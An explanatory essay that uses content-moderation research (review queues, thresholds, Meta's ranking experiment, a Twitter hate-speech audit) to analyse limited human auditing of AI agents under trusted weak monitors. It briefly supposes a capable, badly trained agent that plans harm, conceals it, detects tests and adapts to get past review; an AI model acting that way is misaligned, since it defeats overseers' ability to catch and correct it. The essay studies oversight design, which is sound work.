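# What content moderation shows about limited human auditing of AI agents

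## How a weak filter and a few human reviewers work together

Content moderation means finding posts that break an online platform's rules and removing them, labelling them or showing them to fewer people. The largest platforms receive far more posts than any staff could read, so automated systems score every post and people look at a small share. AI developers have started to oversee AI agents in a similar way. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking its own actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. A busy agent takes more actions than anyone can check, so a second model scores the actions and people check those that look most suspicious.

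The following terms apply to both content moderation and the auditing of AI agents. The *monitor* is the automated system that scores items to determine which ones people see. A *reviewer* is a person who judges the items the monitor passes on, and an *auditor* is a reviewer who judges an AI agent's actions. *Escalation* means passing an item from the monitor to a reviewer. The *audit budget* is the number or share of items that people can check in a given period. Platforms have worked within audit budgets for years, and outsiders have measured some of the results. The record for agents is much shorter, so it makes sense to look at moderation first.

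### The path of a post

Facebook at first had no automated monitor. Users reported posts and staff reviewed the reports in chronological order, according to *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020), an account by two of the company's directors. By 2020, software checked posts first. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical process on a large network. A classifier, a model that learns from past examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule, scores each post as it arrives. If its confidence is very high, the platform may remove the post at once. If the post is only suspicious, it goes to paid reviewers, and the platform can show it lower in users' feeds until they review it. Posts that users report go to the same reviewers.

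Scoring a post and acting on it are separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a post is hate speech, after which a different system deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. The action changes at a set score, called a *threshold*. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) analysed a rule with two thresholds, under which the system decides alone when the score is very high or very low and leaves the cases in between to reviewers. Widening the middle band improves accuracy but takes more human labour, and their simulations showed regions where more review brought hardly any benefit.

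A badly placed threshold explains only some of what a platform misses. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examines 336 posts on Bluesky, a smaller social network, that carried no warning label but closely resembled known harmful content. The researchers' best approximation of the network's automatic rules flagged 47 of them. The researchers then looked closely at 36 missed posts. In 22 of these, a category used by the rules scored at least 0.55 but fell short of its threshold, so a lower threshold could have caught them. Slightly lower thresholds would not have caught the other 14, because no category used by the rules came near its threshold, although some category outside the rules scored 0.80 or more.

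TikTok's European report for the first half of 2026 lists about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them automated and without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). Social Media Today quoted TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the previous half-year were confirmed as correct. If that rate still held, more than two million of the automated removals in the first half of 2026 were mistaken. The accuracy figure covers only posts on which the system acted, so it leaves out harmful posts that the system missed.

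Human reviewers handle the remaining uncertain posts. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer has a queue of posts routed by language and subject, and can pass hard cases up to specialists. In the workflow Halevy and colleagues describe, a post is removed if several reviewers agree, and factual claims go to outside fact-checkers.

The order of the queue matters because reviewers may never reach the bottom. Meta ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule. In a *ranked queue* like this, reviewers start at the top and stop when the audit budget runs out, so they may never see a probable but minor violation with few viewers. King and Gotimer acknowledged that reviewers would become less likely to see low-severity reports about posts that few people were viewing or sharing.

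The last stage is appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to run an internal complaint system and gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions, according to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (Virkkunen, 2025). *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions and platforms reversed around 30% of them. Because users choose which decisions to contest, this is not the error rate of moderation as a whole. Appeals also mainly correct cases where a platform wrongly acted against a post, since the author of a harmful post that stays up has no reason to complain.

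Humans' role in this route is shrinking. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year. Meta (2026) said people would keep making the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts.

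### The proposed counterpart for AI agents

In the proposal for agents, a capable model that its developer does not fully trust does the work. A less capable model that the developer trusts, called the trusted monitor, scores each action, and human auditors review the small share with the highest scores. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, lists this pairing of humans with "relatively trusted weaker systems" as a frontier of oversight research and notes that AI monitoring often parallels content moderation.

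A similar system is already in use. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI runs a model over its internal coding agents' sessions after they end, looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI built that monitor with GPT-5.4 Thinking, a capable model, so the example illustrates the workflow better than the choice of a weak monitor.

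A weak model is easier to trust as a monitor because it is less able to plan harm and conceal it. A highly capable model whose training has gone wrong might do both, and testing may not show whether it is doing so. *Singapore Consensus 2026* warns that models can often detect a test, which makes the results less trustworthy. If the strongest model monitored itself, the agent and the monitor could also share the same fault. The drawback of a weak monitor is that it will not understand everything the agent does. It also cannot be trusted completely because, as *Singapore Consensus 2026* points out, nobody has verified that the overseeing models have the aims their developers intended.

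On platforms, the filter is weak for more ordinary reasons. It has to process an enormous volume of posts, and it handles context poorly. Meta gives the example of a misleading health headline that becomes accurate when someone changes two words. People easily see the difference, but software may treat the two versions as the same post.

Human time is scarce partly because agents take so many actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a later version of the same statement, says that humans cannot approve each action once agents execute long and complex chains of them. People also buy agents to get work done without supervision, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the cost of oversight can undermine that value. Hiring more auditors would solve only part of the problem, because auditors must also understand what they are judging. Manheim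 and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a language model that changes code in a complex system. Even the system's developers often do not understand the effects of such a change, so Manheim and Homewood argue that a person watching in real time provides no meaningful oversight.

### What share of the harm gets caught

The remaining terms are easiest to define with numbers. The following example is illustrative, and its figures come from no real system.

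Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, and 100 of them are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all items that are truly harmful, is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Platforms call this *prevalence* and often weight it by views, because a violating post does more damage when more people see it. (Halevy and colleagues use *prevalence* only for violations that enforcement failed to catch.) Harm on a social network can be much more common than in this example. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers independently judged a random set of Bluesky posts, with a third to settle disagreements, and found 2.7% unsafe.

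Auditors can check 10,000 actions, or 1% of the total. The monitor ranks all actions by score and sends the top 10,000 to the auditors, so the threshold is the score of the 10,000th action. The top 10,000 include 80 of the 100 harmful actions. *Recall at budget*, the share of all harmful actions that reach the auditors, is therefore 80%. *Precision*, the share of escalated actions that are harmful, is 80 out of 10,000, or 0.8%.

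The monitor is doing well despite its precision of only 0.8%. Its queue contains 80 harmful actions, whereas a random 1% of all actions would contain one on average, and more than a third of the time would contain none. The monitor also keeps 99% of the harmless actions out of the queue. Its precision is low because harmful actions are rare. There are only 100 of them and the queue has 10,000 places, so even a perfect monitor would reach a precision of just 1%.

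High precision can also mislead, because a platform can be mostly right about the posts it flags and still leave many harmful ones unlabelled. In the same Bluesky study, the researchers judged 83.7% of the posts that the network had labelled to be unsafe. They also judged 34.6% of a set of "near-moderated" posts to be unsafe, and none of those had received a label. That set was not a random sample, so the 34.6% is not a miss rate for the whole network.

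Then the auditors have to recognise what is in front of them. The *reviewer hit rate* is the share of harmful items before a reviewer that the reviewer recognises. At 70%, the auditors catch 56 of the 80. The 44 harmful actions that get through have done so in two ways: 20 never reached an auditor, and 24 did, but the auditor let them pass. The general rule is

$$\text{share caught} = \text{recall at budget} \times \text{reviewer hit rate}$$

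and in the example $0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.56$.

The rule assumes that auditors learn of harmful actions only through the queue, but user reports, for instance, would add a second route. The hit rate also must be the rate for harmful items in the queue. A figure from a training exercise may not carry over, because the actions that a monitor ranks highly could be the blatant ones that people also spot easily.

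Some estimates leave out the second factor, the hit rate, and are best read as upper limits. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models the review of hateful tweets and calculates harm prevented from "coverage", its term for recall at budget. This calculation is based on the assumption that reviewers deal successfully with every hateful tweet they see, a hit rate of 100%. In the illustrative example, the same assumption would give 80 catches instead of the true 56.

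Recall and hit rate multiply, so each one caps the result. Perfect auditors could catch no more than 80 with this monitor, and a perfect monitor would yield only 70 with these auditors. Raising recall by ten percentage points would bring the catch to 63, while raising the hit rate by ten would bring it to 64, so improving the weaker stage helps slightly more. A bigger audit budget raises only recall, by adding actions that the monitor scored as less suspicious. It may also lower the hit rate, because the queue already holds 124 harmless actions for every harmful one, and people tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

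Whether a second review would help depends on why the auditors missed 24 actions. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who have momentary lapses from reviewers who don't understand enough to spot a given type of failure, and argue that further review can remedy only the lapses. If all 24 misses were lapses, a second auditor with the same hit rate would catch about 17. If the auditors did not understand what those actions did, a second auditor with the same training would probably catch none.

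The rule doesn't account for false alarms. If the auditors wrongly blocked 1% of the 9,920 harmless actions in their queue, they would stop about 99 harmless actions, more than the 56 harmful ones they caught. A full evaluation of an audit scheme has to count these errors too, just as platforms have to count mistaken removals.

So far the example has treated recall at budget (80%) and the reviewer hit rate (70%) as given. Both depend on choices such as which signals the monitor uses, where a platform or developer sets the threshold, and how much time and context each reviewer gets. Both can also change when those choices stay the same. Halevy and colleagues describe people who learn how a platform removes violating content and then adjust their methods to get past the safeguards. A monitor that places 80 of 100 harmful items in the queue this month may therefore place fewer there next month,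 with the same budget and staff. An agent that set out to do harm might adapt as well. We therefore need evidence on what determines the two rates and how far each falls when the source of the harm adapts to the review.

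## Models and a field experiment on what to send to reviewers

Recall at budget depends on which items the monitor sends to people. It can send those that look most harmful, as in the numerical example above, or the doubtful cases in the middle, as the two-threshold rule does. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) built a mathematical model of a platform with too few reviewers and faulted the two-threshold rule for ignoring how uncertain a score is and how full the review queue is.

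In the model, posts arrive one at a time. The software can detect a post's *type*, which stands for the features it extracts from the text or images. Each post also has a cost for every period it stays online, positive if the post is harmful and negative if the platform should keep it. Posts of the same type can differ in cost, and only human review reveals a particular post's cost. The software must decide whether to keep or remove each new post for the time being, whether to add it to the review queue, and which waiting post to give to the next free reviewer. People view a post only for a limited *lifetime*, so a review that comes too late achieves nothing.

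In this model, a two-threshold rule uses only the average cost of each type and sends a post to reviewers if its type's average is close to zero. This works well when costs follow a bell curve of the same width within every type, because the software is then most often wrong about the types with averages near zero. It works badly when costs vary much more within some types than within others.

### What a review is worth

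Lykouris and Weng replace the average with the loss that a review could avoid. Keeping a post has an expected harm, because the post may be harmful. Removing it has an expected harm too, because it may be a good post. Without a review, the software can do no better than choose the smaller of the two, so the avoidable loss per period is

$$r = \min(\text{expected harm of keeping},\ \text{expected harm of removing}).$$

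An example with invented numbers shows how much r can differ from the average. It has two types of post, B for borderline and C for contested. Every B post causes exactly 0.1 of harm. That average is so close to zero that a two-threshold rule would probably send B posts to reviewers. But the software can remove all of them without ever being wrong, so the expected harm of removing them is zero, r = 0, and a review is worth nothing.

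Keeping a C post does harm of +5 with probability 0.6 and −2.5 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 2, well above zero, so a two-threshold rule might remove C posts without review. The expected harm of keeping one is 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the expected harm of removing one is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. Removal is the better choice, but r is still 1 because four in ten of the removed posts are good. Reviewers should therefore spend their time on C, even though B looks more borderline.

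If every mistake is equally bad, r depends only on the probability p that the item is harmful, and equals the smaller of p and 1 − p. Muric and Minton derive this quantity for a system designed to get as many decisions right as possible. A review is most useful at p = 50%, where the software would be wrong half the time, and adds very little at 2% or 98%.

All this assumes that reviewers are always right. Lykouris and Weng make that assumption, as do Muric and Minton, and both pairs leave imperfect reviewers to later work. Suppose the reviewers in the example leave up 20% of the harmful C posts and take down 20% of the good ones. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 per post. The loss with software alone is 1, so a review now reduces the loss by 0.2 instead of 1. At an error rate of 25%, a review doesn't reduce the loss at all, and above that the platform would do better without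 reviewers.

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared sending moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores and sending them the comments with scores closest to 50%, where the classifier is most uncertain. They trained classifiers on discussion comments from Wikipedia, about 10% of them toxic, and also tested them on comments from news sites, about 2.5% of them toxic. The moderators were simulated and always right.

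To compare the two, Kivlichan and colleagues defined *review efficiency*, the share of reviewed items that the software alone would have got wrong. It determines how much accuracy the reviewers add:

$$\text{accuracy with review} = \text{accuracy of the software} + \text{share reviewed} \times \text{review efficiency}.$$

If the software is right 96% of the time, people review 5% of the items, and the software is wrong about 40% of those items, accuracy rises to 98%.

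For review budgets from 0.1% to 20% of all comments, the combined system ranked toxic comments above harmless ones better when moderators received the uncertain comments rather than the highest-scoring ones. On the Wikipedia comments, changing which comments the moderators saw helped more than any change to the classifier. Results were more mixed for the number of classifier errors found per review. At large budgets, sending the highest-scoring comments found more errors, probably because the classifiers raised false alarms at a higher rate than they missed toxic comments. On the news comments, where toxicity was rarer, that advantage appeared at smaller budgets.

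For an AI agent, the best actions to send to auditors depend on whether the monitor is allowed to block actions by itself. If it is, blocking corresponds to removal, and auditors should concentrate on actions the monitor can't classify confidently. If every action goes ahead unless an auditor stops it, a review can prevent all the expected harm of letting the action through, which in the example is 3 for type C and 0.1 for type B. The monitor should then rank actions by expected harm. Review efficiency then equals precision, because every harmful action would succeed without the auditors.

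When harm is rare, the two orders are nearly the same. The queue of 10,000 actions in the earlier example contains 80 harmful ones. If the monitor's probabilities are accurate, they add up to 80 across the queue, so at most 160 actions can have a probability of 50% or more. Among the others, the more suspicious an action is, the more uncertain it is.

### The cost of a crowded queue

A post with a high r may still not deserve a review if many others are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng therefore compare the loss that a review would avoid with the delay it would impose on other posts. Their policy admits a post to the queue when

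$$\beta \times r \times \text{lifetime} \ \ge\ \text{number of posts of the same type already waiting}.$$

The left side is the loss avoided over the post's lifetime, scaled by a constant β. The right side is an estimate of the delay. With two types of post and a longest lifetime of 5,000 periods, the recommended β is 0.01. If both types last that long, the policy admits a C post when at most 50 C posts are waiting, and a B post only when no other B post is waiting. The avoided loss required for admission rises as the queue grows and falls as reviewers catch up. A free reviewer takes the oldest post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review each type.

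Lykouris and Weng judge a policy by its *regret*, the average loss beyond that of an idealised benchmark. The benchmark has the same review capacity but reviews admitted posts immediately. They show what goes wrong at the extremes with a case in which one post arrives per period and the only reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in each period, so the benchmark can review half of the posts.

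A policy that relies on AI alone loses twice as much as the benchmark. If a policy instead sends every post to the reviewer, the queue grows by about one post every two periods. New posts soon wait longer than their lifetimes, so the reviewer is judging posts that people no longer read. Regret under either policy can grow in proportion to the lifetime of the posts, but under the balanced policy it grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime. If posts last 100 times longer, regret under the first two policies can become 100 times larger, while the guaranteed limit for the balanced policy becomes 10 times larger. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed, non-random policy can avoid square-root growth in every setting.

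These results concern growth rates and worst cases, so a simulation gives a better idea of ordinary performance. In Lykouris and Weng's simulation, staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000. Even nine reviewers could handle only three quarters of the arriving posts. The balanced policy's regret stayed close to zero for all lifetimes tested, from 50 to 500 periods. Policies that did not take account of how many posts were waiting did much worse, even one that adjusted admissions to the actual arrival rates and staffing levels.

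Two other models lead to related conclusions. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) studies queues in which a prediction model sorts the jobs. It also counts the effect of a sorting error on other jobs, because the error changes how long they wait. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues consider a language model that answers questions and can pass them to human experts. The system should pass a question on when the expected harm from a wrong answer outweighs the expert's time and the delay to later questions. In their tests on medical questions, taking the queue into account brought no benefit when experts could finish each question before the next one arrived, but it became essential when they were slower.

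A harmful post does damage for as long as people see it, so a late review still prevents some of the harm, but an AI agent that deletes a database does the damage at once. A developer can prevent this by holding the action until an auditor has checked it, but then harmless actions in the queue have to wait too, and the agents may have to stop working. If the developer audits actions afterwards instead, the agents don't have to wait, but the audit can only limit the consequences or prevent a repetition.

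### Learning only from what people review

The discussion so far has assumed that the software starts with accurate information about how harmful each type of post tends to be. In practice, it has to estimate this from reviews, and it also chooses which posts people review. This creates the problem of *selective labels*, where the true answer is available only for items that someone chose to review. If the software underestimates the harm of one type of post and stops sending that type to reviewers, it will never get the evidence that would correct the mistake.

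A common remedy in machine learning is optimism. The system scores an uncertain item as if its review were worth the most that the data still allow. The item then gets reviewed, and the system uses the result to improve its estimate. Lykouris and Weng show that optimism alone can fail when reviewers are scarce. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay in circulation much longer than videos, so reviewing one is worth more, and enough of them are waiting to keep the only reviewer busy. Even the most optimistic score for a video is lower than the score for a text post, so the videos don't get reviewed.

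The reviewer almost certainly never sees a video. With no data on videos, the software estimates their average cost at zero and keeps them all. Lykouris and Weng simulated a similar case over 100,000 periods. About 38,000 videos would arrive in that time on average, and the reviewer saw none. The optimistic score counts how much a review would help with the video itself, but leaves out what the software would learn from it about later videos.

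Their solution reserves some reviews for learning. If the data do not yet show whether a type is harmful on average, a post of that type goes into a separate queue, which reviewers handle first. The queue holds only one post at a time, so it cannot use up the whole review budget. The number of reviews it needs grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so learning takes a smaller share of reviews as time goes on. But this result assumes that the harmfulness of each type never changes. When people keep changing what they post, the platform has to keep using reviews to learn.

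Saketos and colleagues found the same problem in their question-answering system. If the language model happens to get its first few reviewed answers right at some confidence level, a system that trusts this record may stop sending such answers to experts and never correct its estimate, even if the model is often wrong at that level. Their algorithm instead uses the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far. A confidence level with few reviews therefore gets a low accuracy estimate, and its answers keep going to experts until the evidence improves, unless the queue is too long to justify it.

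The same problem can affect the monitor of an AI agent. If the monitor gives low scores to some harmful type of action from the beginning, the auditors' records will contain no examples of that type, and retraining the monitor on those records will not correct the scores. A developer therefore has to spend part of the audit budget on actions that do not look suspicious, chosen through targeted exploration or at random. Random samples can also measure how common the missed harm is. Targeted exploration works type by type, so it can show that a neglected type is dangerous, but if harmful and harmless actions look identical to the monitor, more labels will not help it separate them.

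### Meta's field experiment in 2021

In 2021, Meta tested a system that ranked posts for human review and learned from the results. By December of that year, about 15,000 people were reviewing more than 2 million items a day for the company, or roughly 130 each, according to *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022).

Meta had many *risk models*, each of which predicted a particular kind of violation. Some were machine-learning classifiers and others searched for certain phrases. At first the company gave each kind of violation a fixed share of the reviewers, but this could not keep up when violations changed. It then moved to a single model that ranked posts of every kind. That model was more accurate overall but less precise on specific violations, and it explored too little to respond quickly to new ones. The system tested in 2021 used the separate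 risk models again and combined their scores into one ranking.

The ranking aimed to maximise a quantity that Meta called *integrity value*:

$$\text{integrity value} = (\text{predicted future views} + \text{constant}) \times \text{severity}.$$

Severity is zero for a post that breaks no rule and higher for worse violations. The constant keeps severe posts with few viewers from dropping to the bottom. Suppose one post will get 100,000 more views and has a severity of 1, while another will get 100 views and has a severity of 50. Without a constant, their values are 100,000 and 5,000. With a constant of 2,500, they are 102,500 and 130,000, and the rarely viewed but severe post comes first. (The numbers are invented.)

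A score of 0.8 from one risk model may mean much more than 0.8 from another. The system therefore divided each model's scores into ranges and learned a multiplier for each range from the severity that reviewers had found. A post's overall score was its highest rescaled score. The system updated the multipliers every five minutes and gave reviews less weight as they aged, so a model that had recently flagged many harmless posts soon lost influence.

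The scoring was also optimistic, in that the system raised the multiplier to the top of its plausible values when reviewers had judged few posts in some range of a model's scores. Reviewers could therefore see some posts flagged by a newly added risk model, such as one that Meta built to catch racist emojis in posts about football, before the model had a track record. If they found nothing wrong with those posts, the model's advantage shrank. Lykouris and Weng see this as optimism without reviews reserved for learning, the approach that fails in their video example. The experiment did not test whether some kinds of post went unreviewed as a result.

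Whenever a reviewer became free, the system chose from all the available posts. It gave priority to those whose integrity value was changing fastest, an idea from the theory of job scheduling. A post that is gathering views quickly can do more harm during an hour's wait than one that will gather the same number of views over several weeks. Choosing from a pool also avoids a weakness of fixed thresholds, because lower-ranked posts wait at busy times and reviewers get further down the list at quiet times.

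Meta ran the new ranking alongside the single-model ranking from 9 to 20 August 2021, in markets defined by language or region. It removed the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through because of world events. Reviewers handled 1,184,526 jobs chosen by the single-model ranking and 963,908 chosen by the new one. With reviewer capacity held fixed, the new ranking achieved 13% more integrity value, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 25.2%. The data favour the new ranking, but they are compatible with a gain anywhere from almost nothing to about a quarter.

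Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the new one. This figure probably covers only part of Meta's review work. Each extra hour goes to posts lower in the ranking, so 13% more value should take at least 13% more hours. That would put the total at no more than 6 million hours a year. About 3,000 full-time reviewers could do that much work, and Meta had about 15,000.

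The 13% is also a gain on the platform's own measure. Meta chose the severity weights, predicted the views, and treated the reviewers' verdicts as correct. If reviewers wrongly judged more harmless posts to be violations, the measured value would go up. More importantly, integrity value counts only posts that people reviewed. It doesn't measure the harm that remained among the others, so the experiment doesn't show recall at budget for either system.

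Developers of AI agents could borrow the general design by combining several specialised monitors, weighting each action by how much damage it might do, and adjusting the weights as auditors return their verdicts. But Meta had 2 million reviews a day to learn from. In the earlier example, auditors check 10,000 actions and recognise 56 harmful ones, which is far too few examples to tune many monitors with separate multipliers for different ranges of scores. A new monitor for agents would have to rely much more on artificial test cases or on human judgement about which signals matter.

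### What simulation adds

Field experiments on review queues are hard to run. A reviewer may serve several queues, so a change to one affects the others and can make it harder to compare two systems. Some changes, such as hiring staff, are also difficult to reverse. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to try out such changes first. Standard queueing formulas were of little use because they assume steady arrivals and enough staff to handle them, and Facebook had neither.

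The simulator replays past review jobs one by one. It uses records of when each job arrived, how long the review took, what the reviewer decided and how many views the post received over time. It also includes the reviewers' working hours and skills. Planners can change the number of reviewers or the ranking formula, for example, and see how the same jobs would have moved through the system.

One example concerns three queues handled by reviewers in Texas, India and the Philippines, and a proposal to move one queue to Texas. In the comparison, the work rose from 1,601 to 1,653 hours while the available reviewer time stayed at 1,660 hours, so reviewers would have been busy 99.6% of the time instead of 96.4%. In the simulation, the average time from a job's arrival to its decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds. Jobs arrive unevenly, and a team with almost no spare time cannot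 quickly clear the backlog from a busy period. An audit team for AI agents would have the same problem if the agents' developer hired only enough people to handle the average number of escalations.

Another simulation showed that the best order of review can depend on the number of reviewers. Makhijani and colleagues divided jobs into three groups, A, B and C (unrelated to the types in the earlier example), with most of the valuable jobs in A and C. One strategy finished A, then B, then C. The other gave A and C together 60% of the reviews and B 40%. The strict order did better with few reviewers, because nearly all the effort went to A, but the split did better with more reviewers, because people reached the valuable jobs in C sooner. The published charts use simulated data and hide the actual scale, so they show the direction of these effects but not their size at Facebook.

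Muric and Minton use a simpler simulation to estimate how much a larger review budget would improve performance. They generate 10,000 scores, try 900 pairs of thresholds, and record the accuracy and the share of items that people must review under each pair. The best pairs form a curve that an organisation can use to find the performance it can achieve with its budget. They measure performance with the *F1 score*, which combines the precision and recall of the final decisions of software and reviewers together, and reaches 1 when precision and recall are both perfect. In their main simulation, reviewing 20% of items gives an F1 score of about 0.93.

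Which items people should review also depends on the measure of success. If the goal is to make the most correct decisions, people should review the items whose estimated chance of being harmful is closest to 50%. If the goal is a high F1 score, the cut-off between harmful and harmless is generally below 50%, so the range of items to review shifts down too. The choice of measure matters when harm is rare, because software that labels every item harmless will be right nearly all the time without catching any harmful items.

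The curve from the main simulation does not carry over to AI agents, because about half of the simulated items belong to the class the system is meant to detect. Muric and Minton also applied their method to real scores from a system that decides whether two database records describe the same thing. They calculated an F1 score above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs sent to people. But they had no true answers for those pairs, so the calculation assumes that the system's stated probabilities are correct. An overconfident system would therefore score higher on this test than one whose probabilities were accurate.

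## An audit of Twitter and a simulation of its review staff

Meta's experiment did not show how much harm remained in posts that reviewers never saw. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports an audit of Twitter, now called X, that measured how much hate speech stayed online, whether or not reviewers had seen it. Most outside counts of hate on X start from a list of keywords, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform*. Such a list can also pick up posts by people who are only quoting an insult they received.

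### How the audit worked

The researchers started with all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, which an earlier project had collected about ten minutes after each was posted. They excluded retweets and sampled eight languages and four countries where English dominates (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). For each of these twelve groups, they drew 30,000 tweets at random to represent what people post. They drew another 15,000 per group to represent what people react to, with a probability proportional to the likes, replies, retweets and quotes that a tweet received in its first ten minutes. The samples contain 540,000 tweets in total.

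Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. They followed Twitter's policy at the time, which treated a tweet as hateful if it attacked or threatened people because of a trait such as race or religion. Other insults were labelled offensive and did not break the hate speech rules. Each tweet received the majority label, and one of the researchers checked every tweet that anyone had labelled hateful. In February 2023, five months after the tweets appeared, the researchers checked which ones were still available.

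### What was still online

On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Weighted by the number of tweets in each language, the average was 0.23%, or about 225,000 hateful tweets a day. The random samples for these languages contained 706 hateful tweets, and 562 of them, about 80%, were still online after five months. Of the 144 that were gone, 61 were missing because Twitter had suspended the account. Either Twitter or the user had deleted the other 83, but the data do not show which. Twitter therefore removed between 9% and 20% of the hateful tweets.

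Even these removals may have had little to do with hate. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.2% of the others. Among tweets with similar features and similar authors, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference for hateful tweets was 0.2 points, and at most 2.8 points in other versions of the analysis.

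About 20% of tweets containing violent hate, such as a call to kill members of a group, disappeared, the same rate as for other hateful tweets. The audit included only 60 violent tweets, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than 15 points. Hateful tweets that drew many early reactions were no more likely to disappear than those that drew few. The audit therefore found no sign that Twitter prioritized severity or reach, two of the factors Meta says it uses to order its queue.

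The audit missed any tweet removed within ten minutes of posting. If Twitter's software blocked some hateful tweets within seconds, the true removal rate was higher than the audit measured. The researchers searched the full collection for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to exterminate a religious group, and found five genuine cases that had survived. Twitter therefore did not catch every blatant case immediately, but the share it did catch cannot be calculated from the survivors alone.

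### Why a poor classifier can be a useful monitor

The researchers next tested whether software could have found the hateful tweets. They ran publicly available classifiers on the labelled tweets. The best in all eight languages was Perspective API, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a newer large language model that gave a yes or no for each tweet, reached high recall only with very low precision.

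Many of the false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful. These made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Offensive tweets use many of the same words as hateful ones and are far more common. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied tweets from the same day using a broader definition of hate, and found between 2.5 and 19 offensive tweets for every hateful one, depending on the language.

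Yet about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Some rough arithmetic, using the averages across languages, shows how much this helps reviewers. Out of 100,000 tweets, about 290 are hateful. If reviewers check the 3,200 with the highest scores, they will see about 145 of them, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{145}{3{,}200} \approx 4.5\%.$$

A random selection of 3,200 tweets would contain about nine hateful ones. The 3,200 that the monitor selects contain 145, about 16 times as many, but reviewers still see 21 acceptable tweets for every hateful one. Removing all 3,200 automatically would delete 3,055 acceptable tweets to catch the 145 hateful ones.

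The same scores can be bad for deciding and good for ranking. To decide alone, software needs a threshold above which most tweets are hateful, but to rank well, it only has to score hateful tweets higher than most harmless ones. In the example, about 3% of the harmless tweets are in the top 3,200, so a typical hateful tweet outscores 97% of harmless tweets. But there are so many harmless tweets that this 3% greatly outnumbers the hateful tweets. If half of all tweets were hateful and the scores separated the two groups equally well, precision at the same threshold would be about 94%.

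This is one reason test results can be misleading. Tonneau and colleagues measured *average precision*, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. It was 87% on test cases written to probe known difficulties, 40% on existing research datasets and 9% on random tweets. Differences in content also contributed to the drop, particularly because political hate was more common on Twitter than in most of the research datasets. A developer who tests a monitor for AI agents on a collection full of harmful actions should expect much lower precision in actual use.

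Reviewers find fewer hateful tweets per review as they move down the ranking. Tonneau and colleagues found that, in most languages, reviewing 1% of tweets would catch 20–40% of the hateful ones, and reviewing 10% would catch 70–90%. Under their broader definition, about 700 of 100,000 tweets are hateful. At the midpoints of these ranges, reviewers would find 210 hateful tweets in the first 1,000 reviews and 350 in the next 9,000, so the share of reviewed tweets that are hateful would fall from 21% to about 4%.

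### How many reviewers Twitter would have needed

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* also simulates a team of reviewers who work down such a ranking. Each person reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three people judge every tweet, so each additional reviewer lets the team cover about 267 more tweets a day. The researchers chose three reviews per tweet because their own labellers often disagreed. Platforms often use only one, so this assumption probably overstates the staff required.

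The staffing figures come from X's *DSA Transparency Report 2023* (2023), which lists 2,294 people in content moderation, all proficient in English and far fewer in other languages. The researchers assumed that 31% of the staff's effort went to hate speech, because that was its share of X's manual decisions in 2024. That leaves about 710 reviewers for hate speech in English and four for hate speech in Arabic. At the assumed speed, they could check roughly one in 270 English tweets and one in 12,000 Arabic tweets.

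The following table combines these staff numbers with the audit's results for each language.

| Language | Share of all original tweets | Hateful tweets | Average precision of best model | Proficient moderation staff, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.6% | 0.19% | 0.11 | 2,294 |
| Spanish | 6.7% | 0.32% | 0.28 | 20 |
| Arabic | 6.6% | 0.25% | 0.08 | 12 |
| Portuguese | 5.4% | 0.11% | 0.21 | 41 |
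| Indonesian | 2.9% | 0.12% | 0.08 | not reported |
| Turkish | 2.2% | 0.50% | 0.02 | not reported |
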